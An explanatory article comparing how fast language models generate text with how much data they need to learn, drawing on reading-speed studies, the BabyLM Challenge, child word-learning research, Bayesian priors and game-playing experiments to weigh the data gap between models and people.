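# Fast thinking, slow learning: how AI inference speed and learning efficiency compare with people's

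## What are thinking speed and learning efficiency, and why are they different things?

Thinking speed is how quickly a person or machine can answer a question using what it already knows. Learning efficiency is how little data or practice it needs to acquire a new skill, which researchers mostly call sample efficiency or data efficiency. Everyday speech uses "quick" for both, so a "quick" student may be one who answers promptly or one who needs to hear something only once.

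Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, combine fast thinking with inefficient learning. They produce text many times faster than a person can read it, but they need to learn from far more text than a person could ever read. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, estimates that a child encounters roughly 10 to 100 million words by adolescence, while a competitive model is trained on trillions of tokens (word fragments).

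### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets the strength of each connection. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and over a great many adjustments the network comes to hold patterns that no programmer put there. Most leading models share a design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the model identify which parts of the input matter most, such as the words that settle the meaning of a sentence.

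The network takes in and produces text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training algorithm then shifts the weights in a direction that would have reduced the penalty. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

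A pretrained model can continue a document but is not much of an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model makes many attempts at a task (each complete attempt is a rollout), a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as manufacturing data, in which developers use computing power to generate and check attempts until they find good examples, then train the model to predict them.

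After training, the developer normally freezes the weights and deploys the model. Running a trained model to get output is called inference. The system turns the user's request into tokens, and the network computes probabilities for the next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole network again on the longer text, producing the answer one token at a time. This process doesn't change the weights, however many conversations the model has.

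The context does vary. It consists of the instructions, documents and conversation so far, along with the model's own output. The context window is the most context a model can work with at once, and in the leading models of October 2026 it is about a million tokens, or some 750,000 words. A model can pick up a good deal from its context, such as the rules of an invented game, but none of that has gone into the weights when the conversation ends.

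### How fast is fast?

The company Artificial Analysis measures how quickly commercial models deliver text. In late October 2026, the highest-scoring model on its *LLM Leaderboard*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, produced 83 tokens a second, or about 3,700 words a minute at three-quarters of a word per token.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The model therefore writes about sixteen times faster than a typical adult reads. Reading aloud is perhaps the fairer comparison, since the person is then also producing words. Brysbaert's average for reading aloud is 183 words a minute, which makes the model about twenty times faster. The fastest model on the leaderboard, Celeris-1, reached 1,663 tokens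 a second, over 300 times silent reading speed.

These rates slightly overstate the models' speed. Many current systems generate a lot of reasoning before the visible answer, and the October figures leave out that wait. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has included it in output speed only since 3 November 2026. On the October leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon took about 104 seconds to begin its output, and Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting took nearly eleven minutes. Still, at 83 tokens a second, 104 seconds is enough for about 8,600 tokens of reasoning, which would take a person about 27 minutes just to read.

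Also, words per minute measures text, which is not the same as thought. Some models on the leaderboard are faster but score lower on ability. K2 Horizon 375B A23B ran at 681 tokens a second and scored 18 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations, while Gemini 4 Carbon ran at an eighth of that rate and scored 59. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, with a wait of about five seconds, and 58 at the highest effort, while its rate rose only from 80 to 97 tokens a second. That gain came mostly from more thinking rather than faster thinking.

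### Counting the examples

Patel informally defines sample efficiency as how much data a learner has to see in a domain before it can work there fluently and competently. We can make this exact by choosing a task and a level of performance q, such as 90% of answers correct, and writing n(q) for the number of examples the learner needs to reach q. Of two learners, the one with the smaller n(q) is more sample-efficient at that task and level.

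Two invented learners show why speed does not come into it. Suppose that after n examples a learner gets a fraction

q(n) = n / (n + k)

of its answers right, where k is a constant that differs between learners. (When n equals k the learner gets half of them right.) Turning the formula round gives n(q) = k × q / (1 − q), so reaching 90% takes 9k examples. Learner A answers any question in one second and has k = 10,000. Learner B needs a full minute for each answer and has k = 10. Their learning curves run as follows.

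| Examples seen | A: one second per answer | B: one minute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% correct | 50% correct |
| 90 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90,000 | 90% | 99.99% |

If training stops after A has seen 90,000 examples and B has seen 90, both score 90% on the same exam. A finishes sixty times sooner, so anyone who saw only the exam would think A was the quicker mind. On a subject new to both, with the same values of k, B reaches 90% again after 90 examples, while A, after the same number, gets fewer than one answer in a hundred right. Moving A to hardware ten times faster would cut its answering time to a tenth of a second but wouldn't change its column of the table.

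Neither the time per answer nor the calendar time that learning takes is part of n(q). Calendar time also depends on how many examples a learner can work through at once, so a data centre may get through A's 90,000 examples before B has finished its 90.

Real learning curves can cross, so that one learner is ahead after ten examples and behind after ten thousand. Neither is then simply "more efficient" until we choose a level q. The unit matters too. An example might be a token of text, a worked solution or one attempt at a game, and n(q) for one unit is a poor guide to n(q) for another. It is also hard to decide where to start counting. Someone who already speaks Spanish will need fewer lessons to learn Italian than someone who speaks only English, but it isn't clear whether the Spanish lessons should count. What a learner brings to a task before seeing any of its data is its prior, and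 a low n(q) can reflect a rich prior as easily as a good way of learning.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

That last difficulty is central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. He argued that when a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data, and it may not be good at anything else.

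Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from practice to the test. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they could not have known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. This is close to comparing n(q), but it also accounts for what each learner knew at the start and how new the test is. The definition does not include time; Chollet deals with time efficiency and computation efficiency separately.

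Chollet's formal model separates the learner from what it produces. An "intelligent system" generates a "skill program", which does the task. During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and a scoring function returns a score and feedback. The intelligent system uses the feedback to update itself and generate a new skill program. During evaluation, only the last skill program takes part, and it is frozen. In Chollet's example of a game-playing network, the training algorithm is part of the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a skill program. Chollet adds that a child taking a school test is different because the child keeps adapting during the test.

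By this account, a deployed language model with fixed weights looks more like a product of intelligence than an example of it. That description doesn't fit perfectly, though. Chollet allows a skill program some working memory and some ability to adapt within its task, and a million-token context window gives a model a lot of working memory.

Chollet did not claim to have found the "one true" definition, and his can be disputed. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, one speaker doubts that the ordinary, broad notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself. That weaker claim is enough to make sample efficiency worth measuring. Saldaña Ulloa goes further than Chollet and holds that, on this definition, the gap in data between people and models becomes a difference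 in kind. That seems too strong, because efficiency is a quantity, and two systems can differ in it by a little or by a factor of a million.

### Three forms of superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms people across nearly every field of thought. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms it could take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. It does best on work that can be divided into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. It can do intellectual work that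 people cannot do in practice, roughly as people can do things other animals cannot.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet to show how these differ. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Quality can't be compared this way, because it is unclear what multiplying it by ten would mean. Sample efficiency can at least be measured, which is part of its appeal as a candidate for what quality consists of.

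Today's models already have something of the first two forms. They write many times faster than people read, and a developer can run as many copies as the available chips will support. Bostrom doesn't mention learning in his definition of quality, so a mind might be smarter in kind because it reasons better, or holds more in view at once, while learning no more efficiently than a person does. He also distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. The three forms are good at different tasks directly, but he thought that any of them could eventually develop the others. If he is right, a fast system running in many copies might work out how to learn efficiently even though it doesn't now. Is efficient learning, then, the part of "quality" that today's models lack?

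## How much more data do models need than people?

Whether efficient learning is the missing part depends partly on how much more data models need than people. The gap is easiest to measure in language, because people and models both learn it and researchers have estimated how many words each takes in.

### Dividing the tokens

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, put the language experience of a child growing up in the United States at under 100 million words by the onset of adolescence. They rely on a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, who made all-day recordings around children and counted the words automatically. For the models they cite Llama 3, which Meta trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, 100 million words come to about 133 million tokens, so the ratio is

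15 trillion / 133 million ≈ 113,000.

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens would raise it to 300,000.

Patel starts from adults instead. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, and estimates that this adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years would give 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, so his figure is rough.) By his estimate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times what a person has taken in by adulthood, and one of 40 trillion is 200,000 times as much. Patel gets "close to a million fold" because he puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens; a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion. He gives no source for that range, and many companies keep the size of their training sets secret.

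The lowest ratios come from older models. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. That gives 6 to 60 million words by the age of five. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years might have reached 400 million. Two models from the early 2020s, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, were trained on 500 billion and a trillion tokens, which Frank put at roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times the human figures.

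With everything converted to tokens, the range looks like this.

| Person | Language taken in | Model corpus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-read 20-year-old, high estimate | 530 million tokens | 500 billion (GPT-3) | 940 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 75,000 |
| Child entering adolescence | 133 million | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 113,000 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 200 trillion (Patel's upper range) | 1,000,000 |
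| Five-year-old in a quiet home | 8 million | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 1,900,000 |

Mixing up words and tokens changes the answer by only about a third, but the choice of person can change it by a factor of more than 60, and the choice of model by a factor of 400. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a 2023 competition, states that models need "3 or 4 orders of magnitude more data" than children, which was reasonable for the models of the time. The training corpus grew thirtyfold from GPT-3 to Llama 3, and the gap with children grew with it, because developers had found that more data still helped.

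### Equal at what?

That growth points to a problem with the division, which compares how much data each learner took in, whereas n(q) counts only what a learner needs to reach level q. The size of a finished model's corpus is only an upper limit on n(q) for any one thing the model can do. Llama 3's corpus contained text in dozens of languages, and 17% of it was computer code. A model that can discuss tax law in German and debug a program has reached levels that no 12-year-old has reached in so many fields at once, so there is no human n(q) to divide by.

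Differences in testing may also explain some of the apparent gap. Frank pointed out in 2023 that researchers often give models complex reasoning tasks and give children simple ones with a lot of support. He doubted that this could explain the whole gap, since human adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for models and have encountered far less language.

A better experiment is to fix the amount of data and see how far a model gets.

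### Training on a child's ration of text

Every year since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small). The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants may use their own instead. In the first year, a little over half of the supplied corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources intended or suitable for children.

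One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests, from GLUE and SuperGLUE, measure understanding, such as whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

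The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words and 80% after training on 10 million. Wilcox and colleagues report that Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a far larger corpus, scored 84%, and that people scored only a few points higher. On this test, then, models don't need vastly more data than people. Llama 2 presumably passed 80% early in its training and used most of its data to learn other things. It was still ahead on GLUE, with 84% against ELC-BERT's 78%.

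The rules, however, limited the size of the corpus, not how many times a model could train on it. The winning model went through its corpus hundreds of times. Wilcox and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first 20 passes. Twenty passes over 100 million words make two billion words of exposure, so by that count the model needed roughly 20 times what a child hears, still far less than 100,000 times.

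The third challenge, in 2025, added a rule that the total text a model processed in training, counting repeats, could not exceed ten times the size of the corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries again changed the network's design or what it was trained to predict. One successful method hid words and trained the model to fill them in, concentrating on the words it predicted least accurately. Another used a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts that handle different inputs. Cleaner data and better-tuned training settings also helped.

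Curriculum learning, in which a model gets easy text before hard text, was again the most popular idea but not among the best. Images didn't help. The only entry in the text-and-image track scored 20 on the overall average, against 31 for the better of the organisers' own models. A new track let entrants use a larger model as a teacher that corrected or graded the small one's writing. The winner beat the baseline by 0.3 points, and the organisers concluded that such teaching is not yet as effective as pretraining on natural text.

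Progress from year to year is uneven. In the 10-million-word track, the best new models scored 42.3 overall, against 37.4 for the best baseline. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry scored 39.0, below the 43.5 of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. More computation didn't reliably lead to a better score in either track.

The most important failure seems to be in learning from context. The organisers wanted to drop fine-tuning from the evaluation and just prompt the models, but found that robust in-context learning does not emerge from so little data. They cite Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who found that "induction heads", parts of a transformer that in-context learning relies on, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A five-year-old has heard between 8 and 80 million tokens on Frank's figures, and can learn the rules of a new board game. Models therefore need at least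 30 times as much data as a child to develop this ability, and at least 300 times as much as a child from a quiet home. The true figure could be much higher, because a model can have induction heads and still learn poorly from context.

The 2026 challenge adds a multilingual track, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the organisers' call for papers. On 8 September, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) led the leaderboard for the English 10-million-word track with a score of 42.25. An automated research system designed their model, which they describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Among the ten entries they list, grammar scores on BLiMP ranged from 67% to 73%. Scores on a test of everyday physical common sense ranged from 36 to 41, where guessing gives 37.5. Models seem to learn a fair amount of grammar from ten million words of text, but almost nothing about how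 objects behave.

### Rules that children rarely hear

BLiMP averages over many kinds of grammar, which could hide the cases where children are most impressive. Linguists have long argued that children hear so little evidence for some rules that they must be born predisposed to learn them. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of mostly child-appropriate text and speech.

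One of their four phenomena is binding. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive has to refer to the girl, so "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong even though the sentence mentions a boy. Sentences that would show a learner this rule unambiguously make up about 0.07% of the corpus. The researchers removed them from the three smaller training sets and measured what the models could infer from the rest.

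Transformers scored 53% on binding after 10 million words, 58% after 30 million, 65% after 50 million and 73% after 100 million (the last with the rare sentences left in). In earlier studies, children scored 58% at around four and 89% at six. At a million words a month, a six-year-old has heard at most 72 million words. The transformers did worse on question formation. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, not the nearer "is". Children scored 38% before about four and a half and 80% after, while the transformers stayed between 52% and 56% however much of the child-appropriate text they were trained on.

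The four binding scores were still climbing at 100 million words, so they don't really show the plateau near 75% that Yang and colleagues describe. GPT-2, an older model of the same design, is better evidence of a plateau, since it reached only 78% after training on 40 gigabytes of text (about seven billion words). If a model of that kind can't match a six-year-old with seven billion words, its data ratio for binding at the 89% level is at least 100. This figure is rough because GPT-2 learned from adult writing, it may be too small to do better on any amount of text, and the children were acting out or producing sentences rather than comparing probabilities, which is why the researchers warn against direct numerical comparison. GPT-5.4, a far larger recent model, got past the plateau, scoring above 90% on every part of the benchmark.

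The models did better on the other tests. After training on 100 million words, they scored 82% on "islands", the parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of, and 92% on when "want to" can shorten to "wanna". Adding the rare decisive sentences back to the smaller training sets made no consistent difference. Nor did scores on these phenomena reliably improve with three built-in biases that might resemble a child's, such as attention guided by sentence structure or a short memory that lengthens with training, though the biases did improve scores on broad grammar tests.

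None of this sets a limit on what models can learn from so little data. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, caution against treating the present limits of such research as limits in principle. They cite a 2018 study in which recurrent networks (an older design) learned the wrong rule for forming questions. A later team used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and its models learned the right rule. The data had contained the evidence for that rule, but the earlier networks' way of learning failed to extract it.

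### One family's speech

A mixed corpus of subtitles, stories and encyclopedia articles differs from what any one child hears. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of recordings made from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and about 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million.

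GPT-2 models trained on one family's speech scored 55% on average on a small-vocabulary grammar test in the style of BLiMP. The score was 58% with the largest single-family dataset and 67% with all 20 families combined. Scores for world knowledge stayed at chance, 50%, in every case. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families scored several points apart, and the differences correlated with features such as how varied the sentence structures were and how much back-and-forth there was between child and caregiver. The models also improved faster when trained on synthetic dialogues than on real transcripts, perhaps because the synthetic dialogues cover more topics.

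These models were trained on very little data. Even the pooled recordings contain only about two months of speech at the highest rate a child is likely to hear, so the models' low scores can't show that children learn better from the same input. The study does show that a word count is an incomplete measure of data, because two learners can receive the same number of words but different amounts of help.

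### Children speed up

The comparisons so far treat n(q) as a total. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) studied how the amount of data needed to learn each new word changes as a child grows. He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents had completed at least three checklists of the words their child could say.

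His model treats every word as a bucket and every hearing of it as a drop, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. The odds that a child of age t says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ,

with a different starting level for each child and each word. If every drop counts the same, the exponent κ is 1, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. The estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. Frank's illustration is that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

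Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The exponents clustered around 1, indicating no acceleration, both when he followed one model through training and when he trained a series of models on larger and larger samples. The same word-by-word method gave high exponents for the children.

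The exact size of κ is uncertain. To say a word, a child must be able to control its mouth as well as know the word, and Frank acknowledges that parents' reports reflect changes in how much a child talks as well as in how many words it knows. The estimate also depends on counting experience from birth. If useful word learning began at nine months, experience would increase fivefold between 12 and 24 months instead of doubling, and an exponent of 10.6 would shrink to about 4.6 over that year. That is still far above 1, so the contrast with the models probably holds.

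Its cause is less clear, because Frank fitted curves rather than running an experiment on children. Older children have better memories and process speech faster, and they also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Simpler speech from parents is an unlikely explanation, because parents don't generally tune their language to the child's level, and training models on easy text first hasn't helped them. Frank leaves open the possibility that much larger models learn to learn, through in-context learning or later stages of training.

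### The cost of one more skill

If the amount of data needed to learn a new word can fall that steeply, the amount a learner needs depends heavily on when we start counting. A skill's from-scratch data requirement is n(q) for a newborn or a network with random weights. Its marginal data requirement is n(q) for a learner that already has a general education. Every ratio in the table above compares from-scratch requirements. The marginal requirement is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to train a person or a model for a new job.

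Patel argues that the amount of data models need for each skill is also very high. He writes that each one takes "at least hundreds of human experts" to produce example answers, write grading criteria and explain their reasoning. An educated person, by comparison, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. As evidence, he cites advertisements from the data suppliers Mercor and Surge for specialists to convert old files into polished Word documents or draft securities filings, and the industry's annual revenues of billions of dollars.

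This is good evidence that developers buy a great deal of expert work. It is weaker evidence about n(q). Patel offers no data for the figure of hundreds, and a number of experts is not a number of demonstrations. A company selling a product also wants it to cope with every odd variant of a task, and may well buy more examples than a model needs to reach the level of a competent employee. (The many attempts per task that models make in reinforcement learning are a separate cost.)

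It would be better to have people and models learn the same task, and the GLUE tests come close. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the human scores come from crowd workers who received training and 20 examples for each task. In the 2025 BabyLM evaluation, the small models received up to 10,000 examples per task, 500 times as many at most, and Charpentier and colleagues report that they still scored below people. The organisers chose 10,000 because it was enough to rank models reliably, so it doesn't measure how many examples the models needed. But the small models scored lower after much more practice, so they were clearly the less efficient learners.

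Llama 2 was tested on the same kind of task using in-context learning, which means putting several examples in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged, because the researchers lacked the resources to fine-tune it. It scored 84%, above every BabyLM model of that year. Llama 2 had been trained from scratch on thousands of times more data than those models, but it needed only a handful of examples for the new task, closer to the crowd workers' 20 than to 10,000. So a model can need far more data than a person to learn from scratch without needing far more for the next skill, at least when that skill resembles things the model has already read about.

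That condition matters here because GLUE had been public for years before Llama 2, so the model's pretraining data may have included the tasks, or even some of the answers. A cleaner test would use a newly invented task, give people and a current model the same instructions and examples, and plot both learning curves. Even then, the count of 20 examples would leave out everything the people had learned before the test.

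## How much of the gap comes from what people already know?

The crowd workers who needed only 20 examples for a GLUE task had been using language all their lives. They may have learned quickly because of what they already knew, and the same could be true whenever a person seems to learn from almost nothing. We can use probability theory to work out how much data prior knowledge can save.

### What a prior is worth

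Suppose a hidden rule decides which cards win a game, and a learner starts with 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, each observation changes the probability of a rule as follows:

P(rule | observation) ∝ P(observation | rule) × P(rule).

The last term is the prior. If a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely rules for which cards win, each observation eliminates the rules that predicted it wrongly, and the remaining rules share their probability. A learner who can always pick a card on which the remaining rules are evenly split halves their number each time and has one left after 10 observations. A learner who updates in exactly the same way but knows at the start that the rule is one of a particular eight needs only three. In general, finding one of N equally likely rules this way takes log₂ N yes/no observations.

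Most observations are less informative than that. If the remaining rules split nine to one on every card, each result carries about 0.47 bits of information instead of one. The first learner then needs at least 21 observations on average and the second at least six. The same prior knowledge therefore saves more observations when each observation carries less information, about 15 here instead of seven.

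The prior also has to be right, since the specialist will never find a rule outside its eight. A safer prior gives those eight rules half of the total probability and spreads the other half over the remaining 1,016. If one observation can separate the two groups, a learner with this prior needs four observations when the rule is among the eight and 11 when it isn't. That is one more than the specialist needs in the first case and one more than the open-minded learner needs in the second.

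### Taking the knowledge away

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people's priors help them in a platform game where the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers built the game, then redrew it to remove familiar cues while keeping the layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

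| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of the key, door, monster and spikes | 4.3 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are real objects | 7.7 |
| Background texture that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 |
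| All of these visual cues hidden at once | about 20 |

The general assumptions mattered more than the specific ones. People lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that things that looked alike behaved alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. With everything hidden, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and wandered almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average excludes the people who quit, the true slowdown is greater than elevenfold.

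The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see, so the researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to how long the program took. The program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption that they do.

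In the smaller game, the cues roughly doubled people's advantage over the program. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones, while the program needed about four million either way. That made people about 1,300 times as efficient as the program with the cues and about 600 times as efficient without them. The larger game was too hard for the program, so we can't calculate a ratio for the version that took people 20 minutes. Players of that version still knew that things fall down and what the arrow keys do. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

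### Putting the knowledge in

The opposite experiment is to give a program some of what people know. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) does this with a program called EMPA. Its built-in assumptions are that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that objects affect each other only when they touch, that some objects chase or flee, and that the player wins or loses when no objects of some kind are left. EMPA isn't given the specific rules of each game.

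EMPA works out the rules by Bayesian inference. It keeps the possible descriptions of the game that best explain what has happened, and uses the most probable one as a simulator to plan its moves. It also explores on purpose by steering towards pairs of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.

EMPA's advantage comes from the games its prior rules out, since it treats all the games it can describe as equally likely. With ten kinds of object, it can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, yet 125 perfectly chosen yes/no observations would be enough to pick out one. A learner that allowed any rule for labelling patterns of 20 black or white squares would need more than a million observations, because it would have to see each of the 2²⁰ patterns separately.

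The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games in the style of the old Atari ones. Everything appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They scored efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program without this knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the rest. (People usually completed a game within 1,000 steps, when DDQN is still pressing buttons at random, so it never had much chance of matching them.)

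EMPA's prior knowledge wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly in many games, even though it kept the same assumptions about objects and rules. Such assumptions narrow the possibilities, but the learner still has to find observations that distinguish between those that remain.

EMPA also had two advantages that people lack. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and the games were written in the same description language that it used for its guesses, so the correct description of a game was almost always among its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work elsewhere. Their results show that a program with suitable knowledge can learn simple games at human rates, but they don't show how people come to have such knowledge or whether a neural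 network could acquire it from experience.

### Could evolution have supplied it?

A common objection to comparing a baby with a network of random weights is that evolution has already pretrained the baby. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that the genome is too small to store trained weights. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the leading models take up terabytes. Three gigabytes is an overestimate, because the genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which a computer could store in 750 megabytes. Much of the genome is also needed to build and run cells of any sort.

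A small genome could still greatly reduce the data a person needs to learn. In the card game, seven bits of advance knowledge reduced 1,024 possible rules to eight, and each bit saved more data when the observations were poor. The genome might hold a design for the network, a rule for adjusting its connections, and instructions about what to learn.

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks the instructions about what to learn are the neglected part. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that AI developers like mathematically simple loss functions (measures of the error that training reduces), such as the penalty for failing to predict the next token. He suspects that evolution built many specific ones for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood.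 They would take up little room, since a reward function, which scores behaviour, can be a single line of code.

But genes can't refer to things a person has yet to learn about. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone addresses this problem with a theory from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing little, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own and might trigger a flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards the body. Circuits in the learning subsystem then learn to predict that flinch from anything the person knows, including the word "spider". A simple innate reaction can therefore come to guide behaviour in situations our ancestors never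 encountered.

A 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues shows how this could reduce the data needed for learning. An infant with an innate tendency to notice when one thing moves another can use those events to learn what hands look like, without anyone pointing them out. If it also assumes that people look towards hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking, which helps it learn by imitation.

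The biological evidence is indirect. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found disproportionately many distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates most of the steering subsystem. That fits a brain with elaborate inborn wiring in those regions and a more uniform learning system elsewhere. It doesn't show how much data the wiring saves, and Marblestone himself describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

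Byrnes apparently doubts that reward functions explain much of the gap. According to a LessWrong essay on sample efficiency to which he replied, he mostly attributes the gap to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The essay's best example of a useful reward is curiosity. Programs that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark, including some in which ordinary rewards are very rare. But a bonus for novelty is easy to write, and developers already use it. If evolution's other rewards are much more intricate, developers would have to find them through an extensive search of their own.

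### Counting what children see

If genes supply few of the facts, children must learn them from experience, and words are only a small part of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, estimated in 2024 how much data a four-year-old has received through the eyes. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres carrying ten bytes a second each, over 16,000 waking hours:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

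The child has taken in about 1,150 terabytes of data. A corpus of ten trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so the child has received about 57 times as much. By the age of 12, the ratio would be about 170.

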